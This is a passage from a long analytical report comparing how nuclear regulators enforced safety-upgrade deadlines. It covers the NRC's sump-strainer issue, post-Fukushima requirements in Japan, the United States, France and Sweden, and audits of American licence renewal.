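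The NRC declared this an unresolved safety issue in January 1979 and considered it resolved in October 1985, according to the NRC's *Issue 191*. By then it had revised its guidance and sent licensees a letter describing the concern. A much more convincing warning than a calculation came in July 1992, when a valve opened by mistake at Barsebäck 2, a boiling water reactor in Sweden. The steam jet stripped insulation from nearby pipes, and fibres began to clog the strainers of the emergency pumps in about an hour.

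The NRC dealt with boiling water reactors first. Research on those reactors' strainers showed that they could clog in ways the NRC hadn't considered in 1985, so in September 1996 it opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to find out whether pressurised water reactors had the same weakness. At first it classed the issue as "nearly-resolved" because it had an action plan. It raised the priority to high in 1998, and calculations in 2001 showed that the danger was credible. In 2003 the NRC asked licensees to confirm that they complied with the rules or to describe interim measures, and all of them described interim measures.

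### Generic Letter 2004-02 and the chemistry

The NRC asked for a permanent solution in September 2004 with Generic Letter 2004-02. The NRC's *Potential Impact of Debris Blockage on Emergency Sump Recirculation at Pressurized-Water Reactors* (2004), the notice announcing the letter, describes it as a request for licensees to evaluate their plants and provide information. The letter therefore did not order them to install anything, although a binding rule already required every plant to have working emergency cooling. The target for finishing any necessary changes was the end of 2007.

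Licensees made most of the physical changes reasonably quickly. They committed to modify the strainers at all but three plants, where they had already done so within the previous five years. NRC inspectors then checked whether licensees had done the promised work. The inspectors' reports run from July 2006 to August 2008, which suggests that most of the new strainers were in place within months of the target. The NRC says that every licensee enlarged its strainers and that this significantly reduced the risk of clogging.

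Proving that the new strainers were large enough took much longer. In 2004 the NRC and the industry began joint tests of the sump water's chemistry. The tests ended in August 2005, eleven months after the generic letter, and showed that the hot water could react with materials in the building to form solid particles. For example, phosphate that plants keep in the building to control the water's acidity reacts with calcium dissolved from other materials. The particles can settle in a mat of fibres and make it much harder for water to pass through. A strainer that coped with insulation alone might therefore fail once these particles formed.

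Licensees couldn't test the real system without filling a plant's cooling system with debris, so they had to use models at outside laboratories and persuade the NRC that the results would apply to their plants. In November 2006 the NRC agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2007 for their detailed responses, and a year later it gave them two more months. It then needed more information from most of them. *Glass Half Full?* (Lochbaum, 2010) reported that in April 2010 the NRC was still sending questions to the owners of 34 of the country's 69 pressurised water reactors.

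Some of the delay came from licensees' efforts to make the problem look smaller. Some relied on a supplier's tests that suggested a pipe break would create less debris than the NRC assumed. In March 2010 the NRC found that the tests did not support this, and the industry ran new ones. The industry also proposed to take credit for the high chance that operators would notice a leak before a large pipe broke, but NRC staff rejected this for the strainer issue. Emergency cooling exists for cases in which such early warning fails, though the argument had some merit as an estimate of risk.

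In December 2012 the NRC's commissioners approved three ways for plants to finish. A plant with little fibrous insulation could use existing methods to show that less than 15 grams of fibre would reach each fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods). Other plants could do further tests or a risk analysis, with extra interim measures. Under the third option, a plant could use approved methods for its strainers and a risk analysis for debris inside the reactor.

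### Closing the issue before closing the plants

Nineteen reactors took the low-fibre route, and the NRC closed their cases between December 2013 and May 2016. Many others had satisfied the agency about their strainers but not about debris reaching the fuel. In July 2019 the NRC closed Generic Safety Issue 191 nationally, reasoning that larger strainers had removed the safety concern. But in March 2020 its web page *PWR Sump Performance* still described the agency's efforts to resolve the remaining questions at individual plants.

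The individual closures continued for years. The NRC's *R.E. Ginna Nuclear Power Plant* (2021) closed that New York plant's case in October 2021. The NRC's *Beaver Valley Power Station, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (2022) closed the case for two Pennsylvania reactors in January 2022, fourteen years after the original target. These are among the latest closures on record, and it is unclear whether the cases for all other operating plants have been closed.

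| Strainer requirement | Original date | Extensions and other relief | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve the first version of the issue | Opened January 1979 | None recorded | Resolved October 1985, reopened for pressurised water reactors in September 1996 |
| Install larger strainers where needed | End of 2007 | Interim measures from 2003 | Inspection reports from July 2006 to August 2008 |
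| Show that cooling would work despite debris | 31 December 2007 | Two months in November 2007, more time under the 2012 options | December 2013 to at least January 2022 |
| Close Generic Safety Issue 191 nationally | No fixed date | None recorded | July 2019 |

The NRC argued throughout that plants could keep running safely. In its *Resolution Schedule*, the agency said continued operation was justified until licensees finished their evaluations, and it asked for interim measures as additional assurance. Later it also pointed to the improved strainers and the very low likelihood of the worst kind of pipe break. Lochbaum replied in 2010 that unanswered questions at half of these reactors were unacceptable so long after the NRC had made the issue a high priority. That September, UCS told the commissioners that the delay had reached 5,132 days, or about 14 years.

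Each side has a point about a different period. The chemistry was a surprise that no licensee could have designed for in 2004. It was also difficult to determine how much fibre the fuel could tolerate, and larger strainers were already providing much of the protection while engineers worked on that question. The delay after 2008 is therefore easier to defend than the long wait over fire wraps, when the barriers themselves were inadequate.

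The earlier years are much harder to justify. The NRC had known about the hazard since 1979, and the 1992 incident at Barsebäck had shown how quickly it could develop. The NRC still took eight years after opening Generic Safety Issue 191 to ask for permanent changes. Licensees could also have reduced the uncertainty by removing more of the fibrous insulation. Some replaced it with reflective metal, which is less likely to block a strainer. This work is expensive and exposes workers to radiation, so leaving some insulation in place may have been reasonable, but licensees could have weighed the cost and dose without waiting for better science.

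Plant closures also took some reactors off the list. Palisades in Michigan had chosen to use a risk analysis but had not finished when its owner, Entergy, announced that the plant would close in October 2018. In February 2017 the NRC told Entergy that no further action was necessary. Later that year Entergy postponed the closure until 2022, and it is unclear whether the NRC then required it to resume the work. A new owner has since been preparing to restart the reactor. In December 2024 Palisades Nuclear Plant (2024) sent the NRC a schedule for its remaining actions under the twenty-year-old generic letter.

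## One accident and four regulators, the upgrades required after Fukushima

The fire and strainer requirements dealt with different hazards under one regulator, so their records cannot show whether another regulator would have finished the same work sooner. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi comes closer to a natural comparison, because regulators in Japan, the United States, France and Sweden all responded by requiring new equipment. They treated late licensees differently. In Japan and Sweden, a reactor could not run after a certain date without the upgrade. The American and French regulators also set binding dates, but a reactor that missed one did not automatically have to stop.

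### What Japan required

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), introduced stricter safety standards in July 2013. One of them requires each reactor to have a separate backup facility, from which staff can cool the reactor if an aircraft crash or other attack destroys the main control room. According to a Japan Times editorial of April 2019, the facility must be at least 100 metres from the plant, withstand earthquakes and have several sources of electricity. It has its own control room and pumps. Much of the design is secret, so outsiders can check when a facility was finished but not how good it is.

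The NRA regards the backup facility as a second layer of protection. The first layer is portable pumps and generators that workers can bring to the building and connect, and a licensee must have these before its reactor restarts. The backup facility is for emergencies when workers cannot reach the building, or cannot connect the equipment in time. Because the first layer is in place before restart, the NRA gave licensees a grace period for building the second.

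In arguments about the deadline in 2019, the licensees said that the facility was only a "backup" and that their reactors were already safe enough to keep running. Yamada, who then headed the NRA's regulation department, replied that the standards had always assumed a plant would have the facility, and that its backup role was only a reason for allowing time to build it.

### Moving the start of the five years

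Each reactor had five years from when the standards took effect, which made the original due date 7 July 2018. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Excerpts on Past Backfit Decisions* records why the commissioners wanted a grace period. Toyoshi Fuketa, then a commissioner, argued in 2013 that if every new requirement applied immediately, companies would stop proposing improvements, because they would know that the regulator might adopt a good idea and shut down every other company's reactors.

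The NRA had expected to review the main part of each plant in six months to a year, but the reviews took much longer. Engineers could not settle the design of the backup facility until they knew which earthquake and tsunami the main plant had to withstand, and the pressure and temperature at each point where the facility would connect to the plant. In November 2015 the NRA therefore decided to count the five-year deadline from its approval of a reactor's main construction plan, and it changed the rule in January 2016. For Sendai 1, in south-west Japan, this moved the deadline from July 2018 to March 2020.

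That extension was easy to justify because licensees could not design the connections to a plant whose own design was still under review. Their case for the next request was much weaker. On 17 April 2019 they told the NRA that they were running out of time because the facilities had become very large and difficult construction projects, and asked it to take this change in circumstances into account.

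All five commissioners considered the request a week later and refused it. Nobuhiko Ban did not accept that finding a job harder than expected was a change in circumstances, and he had pointed out that some licensees had been slow to apply. Fuketa, by then chairman, said he might have considered the request if the reason had been something like a natural disaster. He also noticed that the licensees had not amended their filed construction plans, which still showed the work finishing on time. He argued that if deadlines moved whenever licensees missed them, the regulator would no longer be able to impose upgrades on existing plants.

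The first question at Fuketa's press conference that afternoon was about the decision to stop reactors that missed the deadline (Nuclear Regulation Authority transcript, 2019). Investors took the threat seriously, and AFP's *Japan to halt nuke plants if anti-terror steps not taken* (2019) reported that shares in Kansai Electric fell by nearly 8 per cent and those in Kyushu Electric by more than 5 per cent.

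The NRA then worked out how it would stop a reactor. About six weeks before the deadline, it would begin the formal procedure, in which the licensee could put its case, and about a week before the deadline it would order the reactor to stop. In October 2019 it added that it would not issue the order if the licensee could prove the reactor would already be shut for inspection. Kyushu Electric had just told the commissioners that it would keep its two Sendai reactors shut until their facilities passed inspection. The company shut Sendai 1, the first reactor to stop for this reason, in March 2020 and Sendai 2 in May.

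### Twelve reactors and their deadlines

By 2023, licensees had finished the facility at twelve reactors. The NRA secretariat's *Proposed Amendment to the Rules on Commercial Reactors* (2026) gives the dates for each. The last column below shows what difference the rule that the NRA adopted in 2026 would have made at these reactors.

| Reactor | Deadline in force | Facility completed | Late by about | Deadline under the 2026 rule |
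|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | March 2020 | November 2020 | 8 months | September 2020 |
| Sendai 2 | May 2020 | December 2020 | 7 months | November 2020 |
| Takahama 3 | August 2020 | December 2020 | 4 months | February 2021 |
| Takahama 4 | October 2020 | March 2021 | 5 months | June 2022 |
| Ikata 3 | March 2021 | October 2021 | 7 months | September 2021 |
| Takahama 1 | June 2021 | July 2023 | 25 months | August 2028 |
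| Takahama 2 | June 2021 | August 2023 | 27 months | October 2028 |
| Mihama 3 | October 2021 | July 2022 | 9 months | July 2026 |
| Ohi 3 | August 2022 | December 2022 | 3 months | April 2023 |
| Ohi 4 | August 2022 | August 2022 | On time | June 2023 |
| Genkai 3 | August 2022 | December 2022 | 3 months | May 2023 |
| Genkai 4 | September 2022 | February 2023 | 5 months | July 2023 |

Only Ohi 4 met its deadline for installing anti-terrorism facilities, finishing two weeks early. The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026) reported that 11 of 12 reactors missed their deadlines, and most people have used that count since. Two more reactors, Tokai 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, have also passed their deadlines without finishing, which brings the total to 13 of 14. None of the 14 met the original due date of July 2018.

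Japan's approach looks better when judged by the length of the delays. Ten of the twelve reactors had restarted before their deadlines. All of these except Ohi 4 finished their facilities late, but by no more than about nine months, whereas some American reactors needed fourteen years to close the strainer issue. No Japanese reactor ran without its facility after the deadline, so the public did not bear the extra risk while the licensee caught up.

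The other four reactors in the count of 14 were Takahama 1 and 2, Tokai 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, which had been shut since before the standards existed or soon after the accident. Their delays have been much longer. This is consistent with licensees hurrying to avoid losing a working reactor, because a licensee whose reactor is already idle loses nothing new when the deadline passes. But it doesn't prove that explanation, because the idle reactors also had other work to finish before they could restart, and some are at more difficult sites.

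The policy also meant losing a lot of electricity. According to the NRA secretariat's figures, the nine reactors that stopped were shut for a total of about 51 months after their deadlines. Routine inspections would have taken up some of that time anyway, but for the rest, the policy idled plants that the NRA had considered safe enough to run until the deadline.

### The decision of 2026

In 2025 the licensees tried again, asking for three more years at every plant. *NRA to Conduct Additional Hearings on Requests to Extend Deadlines* (2025), from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry association, describes the request, which the licensees blamed on a shortage of construction labour and new legal limits on overtime. Some commissioners wanted to be flexible, while others thought that extending the deadline from five years to eight could change the risk and would need a thorough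 public explanation.

The NRA rejected this request in February 2026 because it had seen no evidence that limits on each worker's overtime directly lengthened a whole project. But at the same meeting it asked its staff to propose another way to revise the deadline. The commissioners approved the staff's proposal on 1 April. It kept the grace period at five years but had it begin when the NRA had checked the completed main plant, which is when commercial operation starts. The NRA formally adopted the change on 26 August, after a consultation that drew 152 comments.

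Three reactors received later deadlines. Onagawa 2, which Tohoku Electric runs in the north-east, would have had to stop in December 2026 and can now run until December 2029. The deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) restarted in January 2026, moved from September 2029 to April 2031. The deadline for Shimane 2 moved from August 2028 to January 2030.

Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman since 2022, said that it is not a regulator's role to "enforce rules that cannot be followed, no matter how hard one tries". JAIF reported in April 2026 his more general argument that a rule cannot function as regulation once it no longer matches conditions on site. He called the change an optimisation based on ten years of experience and denied that it was a simple extension.

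The best evidence for his view is how long the NRA's reviews took. At Sendai 1, the two main reviews of the backup facility took about three of the five years. The case for Onagawa 2 was even stronger. Tohoku Electric filed its first application two weeks after its five years began, but the reviews took about three years and eight months, and the NRA approved the detailed construction plan only in December 2025. That left one year for the rest of the work. A poor application may be the reason a review is slow, but it would be harsh to shut a reactor on that assumption without evidence.

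It is much less clear that the old rule was impossible to meet. Kansai Electric waited a year and a half after the compliance period began before applying for Ohi 3 and 4, and it still finished one of them on time. Reviews had become quicker by then, and most of the running reactors missed the deadline by only a few months. If the 2026 rule had applied from the beginning, nine of the twelve reactors would have met it, and the other three would have been one or two months late. An extension of about nine months would have been enough for every reactor that had been running, but the NRA gave Onagawa 2 three years.

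Many of the public comments made this point. The NRA secretariat's *Results of Public Comments and Amendment of the Rules* (2026) prints them with the official replies. One commenter calculated that the new extensions, of three years, nineteen months and sixteen months, were far longer than the delays meant to justify them. Another asked why the NRA found no reason to change the length of the grace period but found one to change its start, since either change has the same effect on the deadline.

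The NRA answered that a licensee can concentrate on the backup facility only after it has finished the main plant. It also argued that the change makes no large difference to safety. Until the main plant is complete, the reactor is not running and the spent fuel on site has cooled for years, so an accident that needed the facility is unlikely. This is a good reason not to count the time before a restart, but what matters is the risk of running without the facility, and the NRA was less convincing about that. It expected that reactors would not run without the facility for much longer than they had in the past. Eight of the ten reactors that had run during their grace periods did so for four to four and a half years, so five years would have been a modest change for them, but Onagawa 2 would have run for only two years under the old rule.

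FoE Japan, an environmental group that opposes nuclear power, raised two other objections in its *Draft Questions for the Nuclear Regulation Agency* (2026). It argued that the NRA had contradicted itself, since Yamanaka had said he would consider more time only for causes outside the licensees' control, and the NRA had just rejected the cause they offered. It also argued that permanent equipment reduces risk in a way that portable equipment cannot, because workers have to move and connect the portable equipment during the emergency.

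FoE Japan is clearly right on the second objection, and the NRA does not quite deny it. The official position is that the facility makes a safe plant more reliable, and several commenters asked why the standards then require it. The NRA answered the first objection by saying that it had acted on ten years of results, not on the licensees' request. That distinction is fair in principle, but in practice the licensees asked for three more years, the NRA refused, and six months later it gave three more years to the reactor with the nearest deadline.

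The NRA said the change was not deregulation, because it still wants every facility finished as soon as possible. Tohoku Electric and Chugoku Electric, which runs Shimane 2, told NRA staff in April that they would continue to work quickly. Neither now loses anything by finishing later than planned, provided it meets the new date. The Saitama Shimbun's *Deadline Extension Decided for Nuclear Anti-Terrorism Measures* (2026) called the change a de facto easing of regulation, which seems accurate whatever its merits.

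### The reactors left out

The NRA applied the new rule only to reactors whose old deadline had not yet passed. This excluded Tokai 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, whose deadline was 13 October 2025. Several commenters who supported the change thought this unfair. One noted the odd result at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where unit 7 had been prepared first but has to stay shut, while unit 6 started later and can run.

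The NRA replied that licensees might lose the will to finish early if it gave a new grace period to a reactor whose first one had expired. This argument is sensible and resembles the one Fuketa made in 2019. It also applies to some extent to the rule change itself. The NRA has now moved the start of the five years twice, the second time four months before a running reactor would have had to stop. A licensee that falls behind could reasonably hope for a third move, and the NRA has said it does not rule out another review if outside circumstances change greatly.

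TEPCO has since fallen further behind at unit 7. It had already postponed completion from October 2025 to August 2029. According to Jiji Press, TEPCO said on 26 November 2026 that it would have to postpone completion again because its contractor needed more than another year, partly for lack of workers. TEPCO has not set a new official date, but the plant's manager said it was aiming for April 2031, which would be five and a half years after the deadline.

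The announcement gives some support to both sides. It suggests that the labour shortage is real, although the NRA had found too little evidence of its effects nine months earlier. It also shows that a firm deadline does not by itself get the work done, since unit 7 is subject to the strictest version of the rule and is furthest behind. The deadline has, however, kept the reactor shut. April 2031 is also when unit 6 must stop if its own facility is unfinished, so TEPCO will be trying to complete two of these projects at the same site in the same month.

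### The United States, quick orders and a narrower rule

The NRC acted sooner than the NRA and asked for less construction. In March 2012, a year after the accident, it issued three orders. The first required every plant to have portable pumps, generators and hoses, with trained staff, to keep the fuel cool if the plant lost its normal power. The second required reliable water gauges in spent fuel pools, because at Fukushima nobody could be sure how much water was left in them. The third required better vents at boiling water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima, so that operators could release pressure before it damaged the building. In June 2013 the NRC replaced the third order with a stricter one that also required the vents to work after the core had begun to melt.

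Licensees had to comply with the first two orders within two refuelling cycles of submitting their plans, and by the end of 2016 at the latest. The vents were due in two phases, ending in June 2018 and June 2019. Most reactors met the 2016 date. The NRC allowed more time at some boiling water reactors, where the portable equipment could not work as planned until the new vents were ready. It is unclear exactly how many reactors received extensions, but the delays were short compared with those over fire protection and strainers.

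The type of equipment explains much of this speed. An American licensee could buy a pump on a trailer, whereas a Japanese licensee had to design and build a hardened facility and connect it to the reactor. American companies also took a common approach and set up two national depots with spare equipment. The disadvantage, as FoE Japan described, is that portable pumps depend on people being able to reach the reactor and connect them in time.

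The orders did not specify how severe an earthquake or flood the equipment had to survive. On the day it issued them, the NRC asked licensees to recalculate both hazards with current methods, and many plants turned out to face more severe hazards than their designers had assumed. The NRC's staff then drafted a permanent rule to replace the orders. The draft would have required licensees to protect the new equipment against the recalculated hazards.

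On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that part. The final rule requires protection only against the hazards in a plant's original design, unless the NRC imposes more on a particular plant. The majority considered a general requirement unnecessary, because the NRC was already reviewing each plant's new calculations and could order changes where it could justify them. Many licensees had also taken the new hazards into account in their plans. The two who disagreed, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, thought it made little sense to recalculate the hazards and then let plants prepare only for the old ones.

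The majority's approach avoids spending money at plants where the new hazard is only slightly worse. But under the final rule the NRC has to show that a change at a plant is justified, whereas the staff's draft would have required the licensee to show that its equipment could survive the recalculated flood. The measures licensees took beyond the original design are largely voluntary, so licensees can alter them more easily later. A count of completed orders would make the American programme look the most successful of the four, because it leaves out a requirement that the NRC dropped before any licensee had to meet it.

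### France and Sweden

European governments responded to Fukushima with "stress tests", which reassessed how each plant would cope with extreme natural events and a loss of power or cooling. Each country then wrote an action plan. In 2021 Greenpeace published a study of whether the plans had been carried out at eleven plants in nine countries. The study deliberately covers only weaknesses, so it is not a balanced assessment.

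Its chapter on Spain is still useful because it describes a delay that a completion count would not show. The Spanish regulator gave licensees binding instructions with deadlines in 2012, 2014 and 2016, and by the end of 2017 it reported that most of the work was done. But it did not formally require a new earthquake assessment until May 2015, and the results were not due until 2021. Any strengthening the assessment shows to be necessary will come after that. As in the United States, licensees finished the equipment before anyone had determined what hazards it had to withstand.

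In France, the safety authority ASN required the state-controlled company EDF to create a "hardened core" at each plant, a small set of equipment that would keep working in events far more severe than the plant was designed for. Its largest early component was a diesel generator for every reactor, in its own strengthened building, to supply power if all other sources failed. ASN set a deadline of the end of 2018.

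EDF missed that date at most of its reactors after difficulties with construction. In February 2019 ASN extended the deadline to as late as the end of 2020, depending on the reactor, and required interim measures to keep the existing power supplies reliable. EDF had the generators in service across the fleet around the end of the extended period. The two reactors at Fessenheim never received theirs because they closed in 2020.

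ASN had little choice but to grant the extension. Nuclear power then supplied about 70 per cent of France's electricity, and nearly all the reactors were late for the same reason, so shutting them together would have been a national emergency. EDF knew this and would not have believed a threat to close the fleet. The generators were about two years late. Work on the rest of the hardened core, which includes additional cooling systems, is tied to the reactors' ten-yearly safety reviews and will continue into the 2030s, so the full upgrade will take more than twenty years from the accident.

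Sweden used a condition much like Japan's. In December 2014 its regulator decided that no reactor could run after the end of 2020 without an independent system for cooling the core. The system had to have its own power and water and work even if an extreme event disabled everything else. Licensees also had to make temporary improvements by the end of 2017.

Sweden had ten reactors at the time. Six had the new system by the deadline: the three at Forsmark, Ringhals 3 and 4, and Oskarshamn 3. The owners closed the other four. Oskarshamn 2 was already out of service and never restarted, and Oskarshamn 1 closed in 2017. Ringhals 2 closed at the end of 2019, and Ringhals 1 ran until 31 December 2020, the last day it could legally operate without the system.

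The owners of the four reactors gave poor profitability as their main reason for closing them. The reactors were the oldest in the country, electricity prices were low and Sweden taxed nuclear capacity heavily. The requirement did not close them by itself, but the cost of the new system made them a worse investment. The fixed date also meant that an owner that might have asked for repeated extensions had to either pay for the upgrade or plan to close.

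### Comparing the four

| Country and upgrade | Consequence of missing the date | Share on time | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, backup facility | Reactor must stay shut | None by July 2018, 1 of 14 by the later deadlines | 12 complete, 2 overdue and shut, 3 running with new deadlines from 2029 to 2031 |
| United States, portable equipment, pool gauges and vents | Possible enforcement, but no automatic shutdown | Most by the end of 2016, exact share unclear | Ordered equipment installed, protection against recalculated hazards largely voluntary |
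| France, last-resort diesel generators | Possible enforcement, but ASN moved the date | Most missed the end of 2018 | Installed about two years late, rest of the hardened core unfinished |
| Sweden, independent core cooling | Reactor cannot run | All 6 reactors that stayed open | 6 complete, 4 closed |

Sweden has the best record for punctuality, and the United States is probably second. Japan has the worst, although it had one of the most severe penalties. For public safety, whether reactors kept running without the upgrade after their deadlines matters more than the share of upgrades finished on time, so Japan's lateness alone doesn't show that harsh penalties fail. No reactors in Sweden or Japan did this, though three in Japan are now running past, or towards, dates that the NRA has moved. Most of the French fleet kept running without the upgrade after its deadlines, with ASN's permission.

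The upgrades differed too much for a strict comparison. Japan's was the largest and most complicated, and its five-year deadline had to cover two long reviews as well as construction. Swedish licensees had six years for a smaller project. American licensees had less than five years, but they mostly bought equipment that already existed. If Japan had required only portable pumps, its licensees might well have met the deadline, since they had to have such pumps before restarting anyway.

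The need for electricity also affected what each regulator could credibly threaten. Sweden could lose four old reactors without a shortage. Japan could bear the shutdown of Sendai 1 in 2020 because it had learned to manage with very little nuclear power, which AFP put at less than 2 per cent of its electricity after the accident. By 2026 demand was expected to grow, and supporters of the rule change told the NRA that further shutdowns would threaten supply. The NRA did not give this as a reason for its decision, and it may not have been one, but its earlier firm refusal came when the country needed the reactors less.

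Ownership also mattered. Japan's licensees are mostly investor-owned companies whose shares fell on the day of the 2019 refusal, and Sweden's owners could compare the cost of an upgrade with the profit from a single old reactor. EDF was responsible for the whole French fleet and was backed by the state, so closure was unlikely and the public would bear part of any financial penalty. South Africa's Eskom is in a similar position at Koeberg, where the regulator also responded to missed dates without stopping the plant. With so few countries, the effect of state ownership can't be separated from the effect of a country's dependence on its reactors.

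## What regulators check when a licence is renewed

Regulators in Japan and Sweden set dates after which a reactor could not run without its upgrade. A licence's expiry creates a similar deadline without any special rule. In the United States, the NRC could in theory refuse to renew a licence until the licensee had finished every overdue upgrade, but under its rules renewal is mainly a review of ageing, and most unfinished upgrades fall outside it. Canada, France and Britain instead reassess the whole plant at regular intervals and expect the licensee to improve it as a result.

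### Why American renewal is mostly about ageing

An American reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007), that limit came from economic and antitrust considerations, so a plant isn't necessarily worn out at 40 years. But engineers may have designed some parts to last only that long. The NRC's renewal rule, Part 54 of its regulations, is mainly about those parts.

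The rule rests on two principles. The first is that the NRC's everyday regulation keeps plants safe enough, except possibly for ageing and a few other problems that might arise in the extra years. The second is that a plant must keep to its "current licensing basis" after renewal exactly as it did before. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines this basis as the NRC requirements that apply to a particular plant, the licensee's written commitments for meeting them, and the plant's design basis.

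The applicant starts with a list of the equipment that matters for safety. It removes "active" parts, such as motors, diesel generators and batteries, because routine tests and maintenance should reveal when they are wearing out. It also removes anything it replaces on a fixed schedule. This leaves parts that don't move and aren't replaced on a schedule, such as the reactor vessel, the main coolant pipes and the pump casings. The applicant must show how it will manage ageing in these parts. It must also revisit safety calculations that assumed a 40-year life.

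Under the test in the eCFR, the NRC can then renew the licence if the licensee has dealt with these two matters, or will do so, well enough to give reasonable assurance that the plant will keep to its licensing basis. Renewal also requires an environmental review. The safety test does not cover whether the licensee has finished the upgrades it is already required to make.

If a plant is two years late in replacing its strainers when it applies for renewal, the renewed licence carries that duty forward unchanged. The licensee must still obey the NRC's general regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). But if it had only promised the new strainers in a letter, renewal does not make that promise binding, because commitments keep their legal status unless the NRC specifically orders otherwise (eCFR).

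The ageing review may show that a plant is failing to meet its current requirements. NRC's *Matters not subject to a renewal review* then requires the licensee to correct the problem under its existing licence, but the renewal review does not cover whether it does so. NRC staff have likewise opposed attempts in public hearings to bring a plant's present safety into a renewal case.

For example, the NRC renewed the licences of the two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania in November 2009, almost two years after the original target for resolving the strainer issue. It did not close the plant's strainer case until January 2022.

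The NRC's justification is that it polices current safety continuously. This is a strong argument. If a missing upgrade makes a plant unsafe, the NRC should act at once, whether the licence has thirty years left or three months. Waiting until renewal to demand the upgrade would leave newer plants unprotected for decades and treat two identical plants differently because of their licence dates.

But the argument holds only if everyday enforcement works. The NRC tolerated known fire protection violations for years, and the strainer issue stayed open at some plants for more than a decade after its target date. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plants and Nuclear Excuses* quotes an October 2013 audit in which the NRC's inspector general found that oversight of ageing in active parts, which the renewal review leaves out, was "not focused or coordinated". Renewal matters far more to a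 licensee than an ordinary violation notice, since twenty years of income depend on it. The NRC therefore gives up its best opportunity to insist on overdue work when it keeps that work out of the renewal decision.

A reactor can also run past its licence's expiry date while the NRC is still considering whether to renew it. According to NRC inspection guidance, if a licensee files a sufficient application at least five years before expiry, the old licence remains in force until the agency decides. It is fair to protect licensees from the NRC's own delays, but the rule also makes the expiry date less of a threat.

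### Promises made to obtain a renewal

Renewal creates new duties. An applicant usually promises to start new inspections or expand existing ones, often before the extra 20 years begin. How binding the promise is depends on where it is recorded.

A plant's updated final safety analysis report is the main document describing its design and safety analyses. A promise in this report is harder to change than an ordinary commitment but easier to change than a licence condition. The licensee must assess whether changing the promise needs the NRC's approval, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General explained in 2011. Renewal applicants summarise their ageing programmes in a supplement to the report, and the NRC commonly adds a licence condition that sets a date for completing the promised work. Renewal promises are therefore often more secure than promises made in ordinary letters.

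Under inspection procedure 71003, as set out in NRC's *Post-Approval Site Inspection for License Renewal* (2023), inspectors verify that the licensee has met the licence conditions and commitments that came with the renewal. They also examine a selection of ageing-management programmes and check that the licensee finds and corrects age-related damage. An accompanying NRC notice (2023) refers to six phases of inspection, the last two for reactors whose licences have been renewed from 60 to 80 years. During an inspection that began in January 2022, inspectors read selected procedures and records, watched work and interviewed staff (NRC, 2022).

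The procedure provides real verification, but only of matters within the scope of the renewal. An inspector using it would check a promised programme for examining buried pipes, but would have no particular reason to ask about an overdue fire barrier unless the licensee had included it in its renewal promises.

### The 2007 audit of renewal reviews

In 2006 the inspector general's staff investigated how well the NRC reviewed renewal applications. They interviewed more than 50 people at the agency and in the industry. They read the NRC's reports on 13 applications filed between September 2000 and January 2006, looking for evidence that reviewers had checked each plant's operating experience, which includes its past faults and repairs. They rated 458 passages covering 11 kinds of programme for managing ageing.

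| What the passage in the NRC's report contained | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No review method, or no specific support for the conclusion | 159 | 34.7% |
| Text identical or nearly identical to the licensee's application | 191 | 41.7% |
| Other text that relied mainly on what the licensee had provided | 97 | 21.2% |
| A detailed method and independent support for the conclusion | 11 | 2.4% |

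The NRC Office of the Inspector General described the first two groups, about 76 per cent in total, as lacking substantive comment. The auditors chose the applications to cover a range of plants and used subjective ratings, so the figure does not apply to every renewal. A copied passage also doesn't prove that the reviewer did no work. NRC staff explained that applicants could copy standard wording from the agency's guidance, and reviewers might then copy it from the application.

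However, the interviews suggest that some of the checking really was thin. Reviewers said they generally did not search a plant's own database of faults and repairs, and one said it was too time-consuming or too hard to learn. The auditors tried it themselves at two plants, taking about five hours at each to learn the system and search the records of three plants. They found several matters that a reviewer should have asked about.

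At Oconee in South Carolina, such a search could have found records of degraded coatings inside the containment building. The plant's 1998 application described minor coating failures that the licensee had observed and repaired. NRC inspectors accepted the coatings programme after reading its documents and talking to an engineer at the site. But the plant's database had 20 entries about degraded coatings between 1995 and 2003, eight of them from before the NRC renewed the licence in May 2000, and the coatings were still deteriorating in spring 2004.

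The audit also found that the NRC was not ready to check renewal promises. The first inspections under procedure 71003 were due in 2009, but the agency had not decided how many promises to sample or exactly when to visit. At a meeting in January 2007, one NRC manager told licensees that they had until the last day of their original licence to meet the renewal terms. Another said they should finish two years earlier, so that inspectors could check the work. The inspector general warned that a plant might begin its extra 20 years without complying with its new licence. This risk was greatest where the licensee had promised a new ageing programme, because the NRC had no plan to review new programmes as thoroughly as existing ones.

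Another finding concerned requirements that change after a plant's licence is renewed. In November 2006 the NRC began requiring renewal applicants with a certain type of steel containment to add a programme for parts that are hard to inspect. It did not document whether plants that already had renewed licences should do the same. Two plants with the same weakness could therefore manage it differently, depending on when they applied.

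The NRC formally disagreed with the inspector general about this. Its staff cited a 1995 statement by the commissioners that the backfit rule, which requires the agency to justify new demands on existing plants, did not apply to renewal applicants. The inspector general replied that the statement predated the first renewal application, and asked the commissioners to affirm or change it.

NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, announced that a coalition of local organisations and the environmental group Riverkeeper had petitioned the NRC to halt renewals pending an independent review. The NRC went on renewing licences. In October 2007 the NRC staff promised corrections, most of them due by April or September 2008.

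The agency issued a corrected inspection procedure in October 2008, before the first inspections were due. NRC's *Change Notice 13-006* (2013) describes a further revision that added inspection phases and guidance on choosing which promises to check. These changes address most of the criticism about planning. It is harder to tell whether the reviews themselves improved, because that would require another count like the one in 2007.

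### The 2011 audit of licensees' commitments

The renewal rule carries a licensee's old commitments forward as part of its licensing basis, so the NRC needs to know what they are. Lochbaum (2011), in *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment*, pointed out that the agency's regulations relied on a term that its procedures did not define. The inspector general's audit that year found that the NRC had no list of the commitments.

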